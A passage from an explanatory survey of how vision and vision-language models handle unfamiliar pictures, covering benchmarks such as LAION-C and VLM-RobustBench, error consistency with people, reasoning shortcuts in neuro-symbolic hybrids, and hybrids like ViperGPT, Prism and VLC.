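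The trend persisted when the team controlled for similarity between training and test pictures, and models did badly on a new test of rare concepts. This correlation doesn't prove that frequency alone is responsible, because recognising rare concepts often requires finer distinctions, such as telling one bird species from hundreds of others. But it fits Beery and colleagues' estimate that a recogniser needed 20 times as many examples of a species to do as well at new camera locations as at familiar ones.

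In a 2023 study, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the familiarity explanation more directly. They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, because OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data. They removed the pictures most similar to those in the tests and trained CLIP again on the rest. Accuracy stayed fairly high, so near-copies of the test pictures could not explain most of CLIP's success.

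*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed whole styles from the training data instead. One new collection, LAION-Natural, contained only photographs, and another, LAION-Rendition, contained only renditions such as drawings and paintings. A CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural lost much of its advantage on renditions. To do well on a sketch of a dog, CLIP evidently needed to have seen sketches, though not that particular one. Its success with sketches is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a style missing from its training data.

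### Six invented distortions

If web collections already contain sketches, blur and snow, a test of unfamiliar pictures has to use something the web doesn't have. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found LAION pictures that looked like the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so they designed six distortions that they thought would be very rare online:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
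- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates the colours.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with up to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths, ranging from one that barely affects recognition to one that makes it almost impossible. Applying every distortion at every strength to 273 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, produced about 131,000 test pictures.

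To check that the distortions were unfamiliar, Li and colleagues used a standard measure of the distance between two collections of pictures. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new pictures and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also noted that models found the new pictures harder, but that is weaker evidence, since a picture can be hard because little of the object is left. To check that the objects could still be recognized, they trained one network on 336,000 other pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. Most of the pictures therefore still contained enough information to recognize the object, and the network could use far more of it once the distortion was familiar.

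The team tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept pictures and text. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw 600 pictures for 2.5 seconds each, and after each one had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. People with high scores received a cash bonus.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. The EVA models are large networks that learned partly by predicting the contents of hidden patches in pictures. The ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet alone.

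| Distortion | Best person | Average person | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 43.6 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 |
| Luminance | 63.4 | 53.1 | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 |
| Shapes | 40.4 | 34.3 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 |
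| Stickers | 35.7 | 29.1 | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 |
| All six | 55.2 | 47.0 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 |

The best models did much better than the best person on luminance, shapes and stickers, and about as well on vertical lines and glitched pictures. People did slightly better on mosaics. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the average person overall, but not the best person.

It is therefore no longer safe to say that people recognise distorted objects and networks don't. That was a fair summary when networks resembled the ResNet-50 in the table, which scored less than half as much as the average person. The team chose distortions that are rare in the training data, which makes the usual objection to good results on unfamiliar pictures, that the network had seen the distortion before, much weaker here.

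It doesn't disappear altogether, though. The EVA models were trained on pictures with hidden patches, which may have prepared them for objects covered by shapes and stickers. Li and colleagues also suspect that models identified some heavily covered objects from the background. At the strongest setting, stickers hid about 92% of the object, yet some models still identified it. A model that recognises a boat from the water around it would give a wrong answer for a boat on a motorway. The test has no such pictures, because its photographs come from ImageNet and mostly show objects in their usual places.

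The test also has no new kinds of object or event, since every picture belongs to one of 16 familiar classes and both people and models must choose from that list. A person who sees a motorised unicycle for the first time can say that it has one wheel, carries a rider and is coming closer. Nobody in this experiment could score for such an answer, or for noticing that none of the 16 icons fitted. LAION-C tests a severe covariate shift, so it is good evidence about how models handle a stop sign under wet snow but poor evidence about how they handle the police officer at the junction.

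### Do machines and people fail on the same images?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still make completely different mistakes. Researchers measure the overlap with error consistency. For each image, they record whether each observer was right or wrong, and then calculate

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers were right or both were wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their mistakes were unrelated. For accuracies p and q, it is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

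Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 images right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the images. If they are both right on 70 images and both wrong on 10, they agree on 80%, and their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A value of 1 would mean that they failed on the same 20 images, and a value of 0 would mean that their mistakes overlapped only as much as chance predicts.

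Robert Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). They collected over 85,000 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures and compared them with the answers of many networks, including CLIP. The best networks matched human accuracy on most of the sets, and some exceeded it. Their mistakes still differed clearly from human ones, though less so for networks trained on much larger collections. Four years later, error consistency between models and people on LAION-C was still no higher than about 0.45.

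*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with the 2021 answers. Xu and colleagues grouped the distortions by how far human accuracy fell, and left out the group in which people did no better than chance. Earlier comparisons had often averaged over all strengths of a distortion, including those at which people were only guessing. Xu and colleagues also checked whether a person and a model that both failed on a picture gave the same wrong answer.

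No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another. CLIP and BLIP, another model trained on captioned pictures, were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks made fairly human-like mistakes on mildly distorted pictures, but under strong noise or blur their error consistency with people fell almost to zero. Vision transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a grid of patches, showed the opposite pattern. They were often more accurate than convolutional networks on nearly clean pictures, but their mistakes under mild distortion were less human-like.

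Xu and colleagues suggest that learning from language may make CLIP and BLIP more human-like. Their comparison can't establish this, because all the convolutional networks and most of the transformers learned only from ImageNet, while CLIP and BLIP learned from far larger and more varied collections. Fang and colleagues' experiment gives reason to suspect that the pictures matter more than the words, although they measured accuracy, not the pattern of mistakes.

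A safety driver who expects a car to struggle where people do will be caught off guard when it makes mistakes a person wouldn't. But a person and a machine with different weaknesses can also correct each other. In the example above, both would be wrong on 20 images if their errors coincided completely and on only 4 if their errors were unrelated. This helps only if the person checks the machine's answer before the machine acts on it, and in a car there may not be time.

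### Models that answer questions in words

A vision-language model (VLM) passes the output of an image network to a language model, which can answer questions about the picture. VLMs don't need a fixed list of labels, so in principle they can describe objects that no one defined a category for. Several groups have tested the limits of this ability.

*On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested these models on synthetic images, natural shifts, and specialised material such as medical scans and pictures of molecules. The models were unreliable outside common kinds of picture. The team considered three possible reasons: the model may misunderstand what a category name means, its image network may fail to extract the relevant details, or it may have both but fail to connect them. They identified the third as the main obstacle.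 This is a grounding problem like the one in hybrid systems, but here no one can find it by inspecting a table of concepts.

Showing the model a few solved examples along with the question improved its answers considerably. The benefit shrank when the examples differed from the test pictures in appearance, in the mix of labels, or in which misleading cues they contained. A hospital could collect a few solved examples from its own scanner, but a driver would have none for a strange object encountered only once.

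In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) ran the broadest of these tests on changes in appearance. They used 42 kinds of corruption at three strengths each, plus 7 simple changes such as turning the picture upside down, making 133 corrupted settings. They tested 11 models with published weights, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 and 30 billion adjustable values. They did not test the leading commercial models, which are much larger. The main comparisons cover nine of the 11 models, on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

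Most mild corruptions did little harm. On MMBench, the set that depends more on the picture, 64% to 91% of the mild settings lowered the score by at most one percentage point, depending on the model. A few settings did great damage, and the largest drop was about 34 points, from 88.4% to 54.5% for Molmo2-8B. That model scored 40.0% without any picture, so the corrupted picture added only about 14 points.

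How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor guide to how far the models' scores fell. Strongly darkening the pictures lowered the nine models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1 and turning the pictures upside down by 10.3. Scores fell most when pictures were stretched like rubber or resampled, meaning that their pixels were recalculated at a different size. Saxena and colleagues suspect that these changes disrupt networks that process pictures in patches, though they didn't test this. The data explanation also fits part of the pattern, since the web has plenty of dark photographs and few upside-down ones. The resampling result may matter more to engineers, because software resizes pictures all the time and a careless setting in a camera's software could harm performance even in ordinary scenes.

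*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on objects they tend to miss in unaltered pictures. Captions usually name a photograph's main subject, so a model trained on captions learns less about whatever else is in view. The team took ordinary photographs and street scenes from four existing collections and used CLIP and BLIP-2 to score how well each object's name matched its picture. Objects that scored low with both models went into a hard set. The team then asked ten VLMs whether the picture contained the object and, separately, whether it did not, so that a model that always said yes would score 50%.

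GPT-4o got 92.0% of the ordinary questions right and 65.1% of the hard ones. Gemini fell from 91.1% to 63.5%. The other eight models, from the LLaVA, DeepSeek, InternVL, Llama and Qwen families, have published weights, and most have 7 to 11 billion parameters. All ten models scored about 22 to 33 percentage points lower on the hard questions. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's score on the hard questions to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's score on the ordinary questions to 78.1%.

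These drops matter for driving, where a model may need to detect a child half hidden by a parked van at the edge of the picture. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar scenes. Lin and colleagues chose the hard questions because two related models did badly on them, so we would expect some drop in any similar model. Many of the objects are common ones that happen to be small, hidden or incidental. The results show that models overlook such objects, but not that they do so because the objects lie outside the training distribution.

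*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that covers stronger models. Students on a graduate AI course each proposed five questions that seemed easy for people but that leading models got wrong in October 2025. After cleaning, 235 questions remained, of which about 43 involve a picture. The team ran each model four times on these, without tools and at medium reasoning effort. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

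| Model | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 48.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9 |

Qwen3.5-122B had the best score of any model with published weights. With so few questions, each figure has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be chance. The improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is much larger, but part of it may come from how the students chose the questions. They kept those that the models of the day had failed, which guaranteed low scores for that generation but not for the next.

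Counting was still hard. No model averaged more than about 57% on the 21 questions that involved counting things in a picture. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 64.5% on the picture questions but got 83.7% of them right at least once in four attempts, so it could answer some questions but not reliably. Santelmo and colleagues did not test people on the questions, so "easy for people" is the judgement of the students and the reviewers. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these scores may well understate what the best systems could do by late 2026.

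## Right answers from wrong concepts in hybrid systems

DeepProbLog learned to read digits from their sums, without anyone labelling the digits. Training a recogniser only on final answers saves a lot of labelling, but the recogniser may learn the wrong concepts and still give the right answers. This is the main technical objection to such hybrids.

Researchers noticed cases of hybrid systems reaching right answers from wrong concepts from 2018 onwards, and the theory followed in 2023. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) showed that a recogniser with wrong concepts can solve the training problem perfectly, so training it better won't remove the fault. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave a way to count such solutions and identified their causes. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti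 and colleagues, July 2026) is an overview of the later work.

### Pedestrians reported as red lights

The standard example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, otherwise go". Its recogniser outputs two concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian", but the training images are labelled only "stop" or "go". The recogniser could learn to classify every pedestrian as a red light, and the rule would still give the correct answer, "stop", for those images.

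The developer then reuses the recogniser in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light as long as no pedestrian is on the road. The table shows what each vehicle should do and what it actually does, assuming the ambulance is on an emergency call.

| In the scene | Recogniser reports | Car should | Car does | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go | go |
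| pedestrian only | red light only | stop | stop | stop | go |
| red light only | red light only | stop | stop | go | go |
| both | red light only | stop | stop | stop | go |

The car acts correctly in all four scenes, so minimising its training loss does not correct the recogniser. More images of the same kind would not help, and testing on held-back images would not reveal the fault. The ambulance drives on in both scenes with a pedestrian, even though its rule is correct and the program applies it exactly.

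The fault also undermines two other advantages of hybrids, which are that they can give reasons for their decisions and that engineers can prove how they will behave. When the car stops for a pedestrian, it gives "red light" as the reason. Engineers could prove mathematically that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would be useless because this recogniser never reports a pedestrian.

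A shortcut feature such as grass for "cow" causes a wrong answer as soon as a cow stands on sand, but the car's answers stay right until somebody changes the rule. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues accept that the fault does no harm if a system only has to do its original task accurately. But the best argument for a hybrid in the New York case was that a programmer could change a rule without retraining the recogniser, and that works only if the concepts mean what their names suggest.

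### Counting the wrong solutions

Let g stand for the true concepts in a scene, α(g) for the concepts that the recogniser reports, and β for the program that turns concepts into an answer. In the simplest case, where the recogniser always reports the same concepts for the same g, the mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if

α(g) ≠ g for at least one g, and β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

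The mapping gets some concepts wrong but leaves every training label unchanged. The full definition also covers recognisers that spread probability over several readings.

The driving rule uses two concepts, which give four combinations: neither, pedestrian only, red light only, and both. Only "neither" leads to "go", so the recogniser has to report it correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", so the recogniser can report each of them as any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that fit every training label, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

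If the developer trains the recogniser on the car's task and the ambulance's task together, "red light only" becomes the only combination that leads to "stop" for the car and "go" for the ambulance, so the recogniser must get it right. "Pedestrian only" and "both" still lead to the same pair of answers, so the recogniser can map each of them to either one. That leaves 2 × 2 = 4 mappings, of which one is correct and three are shortcuts. With any of the three shortcuts, the recogniser still identifies pedestrians correctly and is wrong about the light only when a pedestrian is present, so the ambulance is safe.

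Concept labels work too, but they have to cover the right combinations. If annotators label both concepts in images with a pedestrian and no red light, 9 of the 27 mappings remain. Some of those still miss a pedestrian who stands near a red light. Labels for a second combination leave 3 mappings, and labels for the third leave only the correct one. One driving dataset has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which make about two million combinations, including impossible ones.

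The number of shortcuts also depends on which examples are in the training data. Suppose a system learns digits from only two sums, 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, and reads each picture separately. Six ordered pairs of digits add up to 5 and ten add up to 9, so 60 ways of reading the four digits fit the training data. For example, the system could read the 2 as a 4, the 3 as a 1, the 4 as a 3 and the 5 as a 6. Adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 rules out every wrong reading. The 5 is determined by 5 + 5 = 10, and then the 4 follows from 4 + 5 = 9, the 3 from 3 + 5 = 8, and the 2 from 2 + 3 = 5.

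Asking for products as well as the original two sums leaves four readings, because swapping 2 with 3, or 4 with 5, changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues, however, state in the overview that only the correct reading survives. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries like these swaps and gives an addition example in which 1 and 2 can be swapped.

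Addition has no shortcuts when the training data include every pair of digits and the system reads each picture separately. This helps explain why DeepProbLog did so well on its best-known task.

### What rsbench measured

A shortcut that is possible in theory may not occur in practice, since training might find the correct concepts anyway. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) built a set of tasks called rsbench to find out how often shortcuts occur. The tasks cover arithmetic with handwritten digits, logical rules about digits and coloured shapes, and driving. One driving task uses real dashcam images, including 16,082 for training. Another, SDD-OIA, uses computer-generated traffic scenes, so researchers can control which concepts appear and test a trained system under a different rule.

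The suite also includes a program, countrss, that counts a task's shortcuts before anyone trains a network. For a rule that combines three bits by "exclusive or", it found 24 shortcuts when the training data covered every combination and 192 when it contained only one example.

The team trained five systems ten times each. Two of them, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN), are hybrids with fixed rules. LTN uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The third, a concept bottleneck model, also reports concepts but learns how to combine them into an answer. It can't learn named concepts from answers alone, so the team gave it some concept labels. The last two are an ordinary network and one that receives its input from CLIP. Neither reports concepts, so the team estimated them from the networks' internal values, which is an imprecise method.

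The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's reports that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. In the digit task, the training data includes only some of the pairs in which both digits are even or both are odd. The last column gives scores for the driving actions after the team added an ambulance rule.

| System | Digit task: sums | Digit task: concepts | Driving: actions | Driving: concepts | Driving: actions under new rule |
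|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| LTN | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network with CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog got nearly all of the sums right while misreading nearly all of the digits, and it used only about half of the ten digits. So shortcuts occur in practice, at least on tasks that Bortolotti and colleagues chose for allowing them.

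The driving results are harder to interpret. Every system did worse under the new rule, as the theory predicts for systems with poor concepts. But the concept bottleneck model had the highest concept score and did worst under the new rule, while the network with CLIP had the lowest concept score and did best. One possible reason is that the concept score averages over many concepts, and the ambulance rule depends on only a few of them. The bottleneck model was also weak under the original rule, which the team attributed to its simple final layer. The table shows that wrong concepts are common in these systems, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in performance under the new rule they caused.

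### What the cures cost

The 2026 overview compares ten ways to reduce shortcuts. The table shows four of them and whether each prevented every shortcut in published tests.

| Cure | Digit sums | Coloured shapes | Solid objects | Dashcam images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A few labelled examples per concept | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Several tasks | yes | untested | untested | untested |
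| Reconstruction | yes | untested | untested | untested |

Concept labels are the most direct fix and usually the most expensive, because people have to mark what is in each image. In the rsbench experiment's digit task, the bottleneck model received 100 labelled examples, covering only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. Its concept score was 0.44, and no other system scored above 0.07. In the driving task, it received about 700 labelled scenes and scored 0.61, against 0.43 to 0.49 for the other systems. The systems differed in other ways too, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

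A version that needs less labelling uses a few labelled examples of each concept as reference points. The recogniser has to assign each new image to the concept whose examples it most resembles. In theory, this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling if images of the same concept form a clear cluster inside the network. Pedestrians in street scenes vary widely in size, pose and surroundings, which may be why the method fell short on dashcam images.

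Training on several tasks requires correct answers for each one, and someone has to find tasks that distinguish the concepts. The ambulance's task distinguished pedestrians from red lights. A second task that also treated the two alike would not have ruled out any wrong concepts.

In reconstruction, the developer adds a second network that must redraw the input from the recogniser's concepts. This exposes a recogniser that reads both 2 and 5 as 4, because the second network receives the same concept for both digits and can't redraw each correctly. The method needs no extra labels, but it requires a larger system and doesn't stop the recogniser from consistently swapping two concepts, since the second network can learn the swapped names. Redrawing a street scene is also much harder than redrawing a digit, because the network would have to separate the pedestrian from everything behind them.

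Sometimes an extra rule is enough to correct the concepts. The driving program could include the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the training images include pedestrians beside green lights, the recogniser can then no longer report those pedestrians as red lights without breaking the rule. Adding such a rule takes almost no effort once someone has thought of it, but the overview lists no test of how well it works. It is also impossible for some tasks, since nobody can add a rule to arithmetic that would make the recogniser identify digits correctly.

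### Making the system doubt its concepts

If some shortcuts remain, the system could at least be unsure about the concepts they affect, but ordinary hybrids are usually very confident about those concepts. A method called bears trains an ensemble of recognisers, usually five to ten, and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. They should all agree about "green light" if the rules leave only one way to ground it, but they should disagree about "red light" and "pedestrian".

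Suppose recogniser A labels pedestrians as red lights and recogniser B labels red lights as pedestrians. When a pedestrian steps into an empty road, A detects a red light and B detects a pedestrian. The car's rule is to stop in either case, so the car loses no accuracy, and the developer can tell from the disagreement not to trust either concept.

A single network that predicts each concept independently can't represent the same uncertainty. If it assigns "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, the probability that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so the car would assign "go" a probability of 25%. The ensemble avoids this because each member assigns a probability of 100% to at least one of the two being present.

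According to the overview, the bears method matched hybrids' uncertainty to their faulty concepts significantly better than other standard methods did. It takes several times as much training as a single recogniser. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains only one model and did as well or better in both its uncertainty and the accuracy of its concepts on OOD data.

However, the ensemble's doubt doesn't correct its concepts. At an empty red light, A reports a red light and B a pedestrian, just as they do when there is a pedestrian and no red light. An ambulance with this ensemble would have to stop in both scenes to be safe, so it could not use the new rule's exception. The ensemble is more useful before deployment, because it shows annotators which concepts need labels. In experiments, this approach needed fewer labels than choosing images by an ordinary hybrid's uncertainty.

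### Whether correct concepts are enough

These fixes all rely on the assumption that a hybrid with correct concepts will also reason correctly. That assumption is safe when an ordinary program applies the rules, but some hybrids also learn part of the reasoning. Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested such systems in *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, using pictures of number puzzles like Sudoku, in which no digit may appear twice in a row, column or block.

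They compared three models based on LTN. A "grounding-only" model went from the picture to the finished solution in one step. Their own model, iLTN, first estimated how likely each digit was in each cell, then repeatedly adjusted these estimates to fit the rules better. They trained it by comparing the estimates with the correct solution after every round. A third model worked like iLTN but received the digits as symbols instead of pictures. The first two models read the digits in their training puzzles with about 95% accuracy.

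Each test introduced something that the training puzzles lacked, and the scores below are for the first two models.

| Test | Grounding-only | iLTN |
|---|---|---|
| Clues use the digits 5 to 9 after training on 0 to 4 | 8% | 62% |
| Puzzles add arithmetic rules | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles that need longer chains of steps | 4% | 36% |

Shahid and Rothe concluded that good grounding is necessary but not enough, and that a system also needs training in step-by-step reasoning. The first test makes it less clear that good grounding is necessary, because both models misnamed nearly all of the new digits. They explain that iLTN still represented different digits differently internally, so it could detect that two cells did not match without identifying the digits.

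The comparison is also less direct than the paper's title suggests. The "grounding-only" model learned from finished solutions, so it also had to learn some reasoning and do it in a single step. The experiment mainly shows that many small steps worked better than one. The third model, a learned reasoner, received every digit correctly but still solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 on average than iLTN. An ordinary Sudoku program given the same digits would have solved the hard puzzles as reliably as the easy ones, so we can learn little from this result about hybrids like NS-VQA, in which a conventional program does the reasoning.

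### Concepts learned in advance

A developer can avoid much of the problem by training the recogniser on concept labels instead of final answers. NS-VQA's recogniser learned from labelled objects, so a rule could not lead it to swap one concept for another. But it still mistook red cubes for cylinders, so concept labels can remove a reasoning shortcut while leaving a shortcut feature in place.

Pretrained networks are another source of concepts, and they don't require new labels for each task. A network that has matched millions of pictures to their captions has probably had to distinguish pedestrians from traffic lights, whether or not the driving rule requires it. In the overview, Marconato and colleagues consider it plausible that such training acts like a combination of concept labels and training on several tasks. They also cite studies in which pretrained models failed to identify some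 basic visual concepts. In another study they cite, language models wrote both the concepts and the program for a task, and reached right answers from badly grounded concepts.

The rsbench scores for the network with CLIP are inconclusive because the team didn't directly test whether CLIP could tell if a picture showed a pedestrian. Instead, they trained the network to predict driving actions from CLIP's output, then tried to recover the concepts from inside the network.

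A developer needs far fewer labels to check concepts than to teach them, wherever the concepts came from. In the ambulance example, a few dozen pictures of pedestrians with no traffic light in view would reveal the recogniser's error, if the developer compared its reported concepts, and not just its decisions, with the pictures.

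## Rule programs on top of vision-language models, 2023 to 2026

NS-VQA and DeepProbLog relied on recognisers trained specially for them, and this training caused much of the trouble with hybrids. Either people had to label every object, or the recogniser learned concepts that merely fitted the answers. By 2023, pretrained models could find a named object in a photograph, answer simple questions about it and write short computer programs. Researchers could therefore build a hybrid from models that others had trained.

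These systems divide the work differently. In ViperGPT, a language model writes a program that calls vision models. In Prism, a vision-language model (VLM) describes the picture and a language model reasons about the description. In VLC, a VLM identifies the concepts and a logic circuit applies a rule that a person supplies.

### Programs written by a language model

NS-VQA had to learn from annotated programs how to translate questions into steps. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) instead uses Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on code from the internet, for this translation. Codex receives a list of functions, with a short explanation of each and some examples of their use. One function finds every part of a picture that shows a named object, and another answers a simple question about one part. Each visual function calls a separate pretrained vision model. Codex writes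 a Python program that combines these functions, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs it.

One of the examples is a photograph of children and muffins, with the question of how many muffins each child can fairly have. The program has three steps:

1. Find the muffins and count them: 8.
2. Find the children and count them: 2.
3. Divide the first number by the second, dropping any remainder: 4.

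The program would divide 800 muffins just as reliably, but the detector might miscount them. Even with eight, if the detector missed one muffin behind another, the program would divide 7 by 2, drop the remainder and answer 3.

The table compares ViperGPT's accuracy, in percent, with that of the best other system Surís and colleagues listed. In RefCOCO, a system must find the object that a phrase describes. GQA questions take several steps to answer, and OK-VQA questions need outside knowledge.

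| Test | ViperGPT | Best other system not trained on the task | Best system trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 72.0 | 58.6 | 94.0 |
| GQA | 48.1 | 44.7 | 72.1 |
| OK-VQA | 51.9 | 50.6 | 58.8 |

Training on the task still improved scores a great deal. Surís and colleagues argued that a single trained network could not reliably handle a different number of muffins or children, but none of these scores tests that claim.

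### Descriptions in place of a program

Qiao, Duan and colleagues (2024) designed *Prism* to measure how well VLMs see, separately from how well they reason. A VLM writes a description of the picture, and a language model answers the question from the description alone. If the language model stays the same, differences in the score come from the descriptions.

The experiment used MMStar, a set of questions chosen because they require the picture. Most of the small VLMs did better when GPT-3.5 reasoned about their descriptions than when they answered directly. When GPT-4o described the picture and then reasoned from its own description, it scored 61%, almost the same as the 61.6% it scored when it answered directly. Splitting the task therefore brought no benefit by itself, and the small VLMs improved because GPT-3.5 reasoned better than they did.

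Descriptions also leave out details. When GPT-4o was given a general instruction to describe the picture, GPT-3.5 answered 48.4% of the questions correctly from its descriptions. When GPT-4o was also asked for details relevant to the question, GPT-3.5 answered 54.5% correctly. In an unfamiliar scene, it may not be clear beforehand which details to ask for. For example, a description of a junction could list the cars and the green light but omit the police officer's raised hand.

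### Adding 640 and 280

Prism's reasoner is a trained network, so it is not guaranteed to apply a rule the same way every time. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) replaces this network with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, in a system called VLC.

Suppose the picture shows the handwritten numbers 640 and 280, one above the other. The VLM receives the picture, a few solved examples and the question of which two numbers it shows. It replies "640, 280", and ordinary software converts the numbers to binary:

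| | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 280 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit works from right to left. In each column, let a and b be the two digits and c the carry from the column before. Then

- x is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1
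- the sum digit is 1 if exactly one of x and c is 1
- the next carry is 1 if a and b are both 1, or if x and c are both 1.

No column here has two 1s, so nothing carries. The output, 1110011000, is 920 in binary.

If the VLM misreads the 6 as an 8, both numbers have a 1 in the column for 8, so the circuit writes 0 there and carries 1 to the left. It carries correctly through the remaining columns and outputs 1,120, which is the correct sum of 840 and 280 but not of the numbers in the picture.

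The circuit is not essential. On one of their tasks, Chen and colleagues replaced it with a short Python program, which also executes the rule exactly, and the scores were nearly identical.

### From three digits to seven

Chen and colleagues tested VLC on three tasks. The first was adding two numbers. The second was XOR over a row of handwritten 0s and 1s, where the answer is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. The third was judging whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour in a picture of coloured squares, triangles and circles.

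For each task, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with 7 billion weights, on 10,000 pictures. Depending on the task, these showed three-digit numbers, rows of three digits, or three objects. They then tested the model on pictures with three, five and seven digits or objects. Its instructions stated the rule in words. VLC used the same VLM without fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

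| System | Addition: 3 | 5 | 7 | XOR: 3 | 5 | 7 | Shapes: 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM as released | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 71.7 | 49.5 | 50.1 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 66.6 |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 79.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 99.8 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 57.8 |
| Prism | 50.2 | 46.2 | 30.7 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 58.3 | 55.1 | 56.4 |
| ViperGPT | 19.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 45.4 | 42.7 | 96.6 | 91.2 | 84.7 |
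| VLC | 54.6 | 57.8 | 52.1 | 97.4 | 72.8 | 60.3 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 92.2 |

The fine-tuned VLM scored best on every task at the size it was trained on, but when adding longer numbers it did even worse than the VLM without fine-tuning. It had learned a way of adding that worked for three digits, much as Marcus's networks had learned a way of copying that worked for even numbers. VLC's accuracy on addition hardly changed with the length of the numbers, but it failed on nearly half the pictures at every length.

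Guessing gives about 50% on XOR, so VLC's 60.3% on seven digits is a modest result. Prism was at chance throughout because its language model could add but not do XOR. ViperGPT's programs, which GPT-4o wrote for this study, were correct on all three tasks, but ViperGPT still failed at addition because its detector could not pick out the individual digits.

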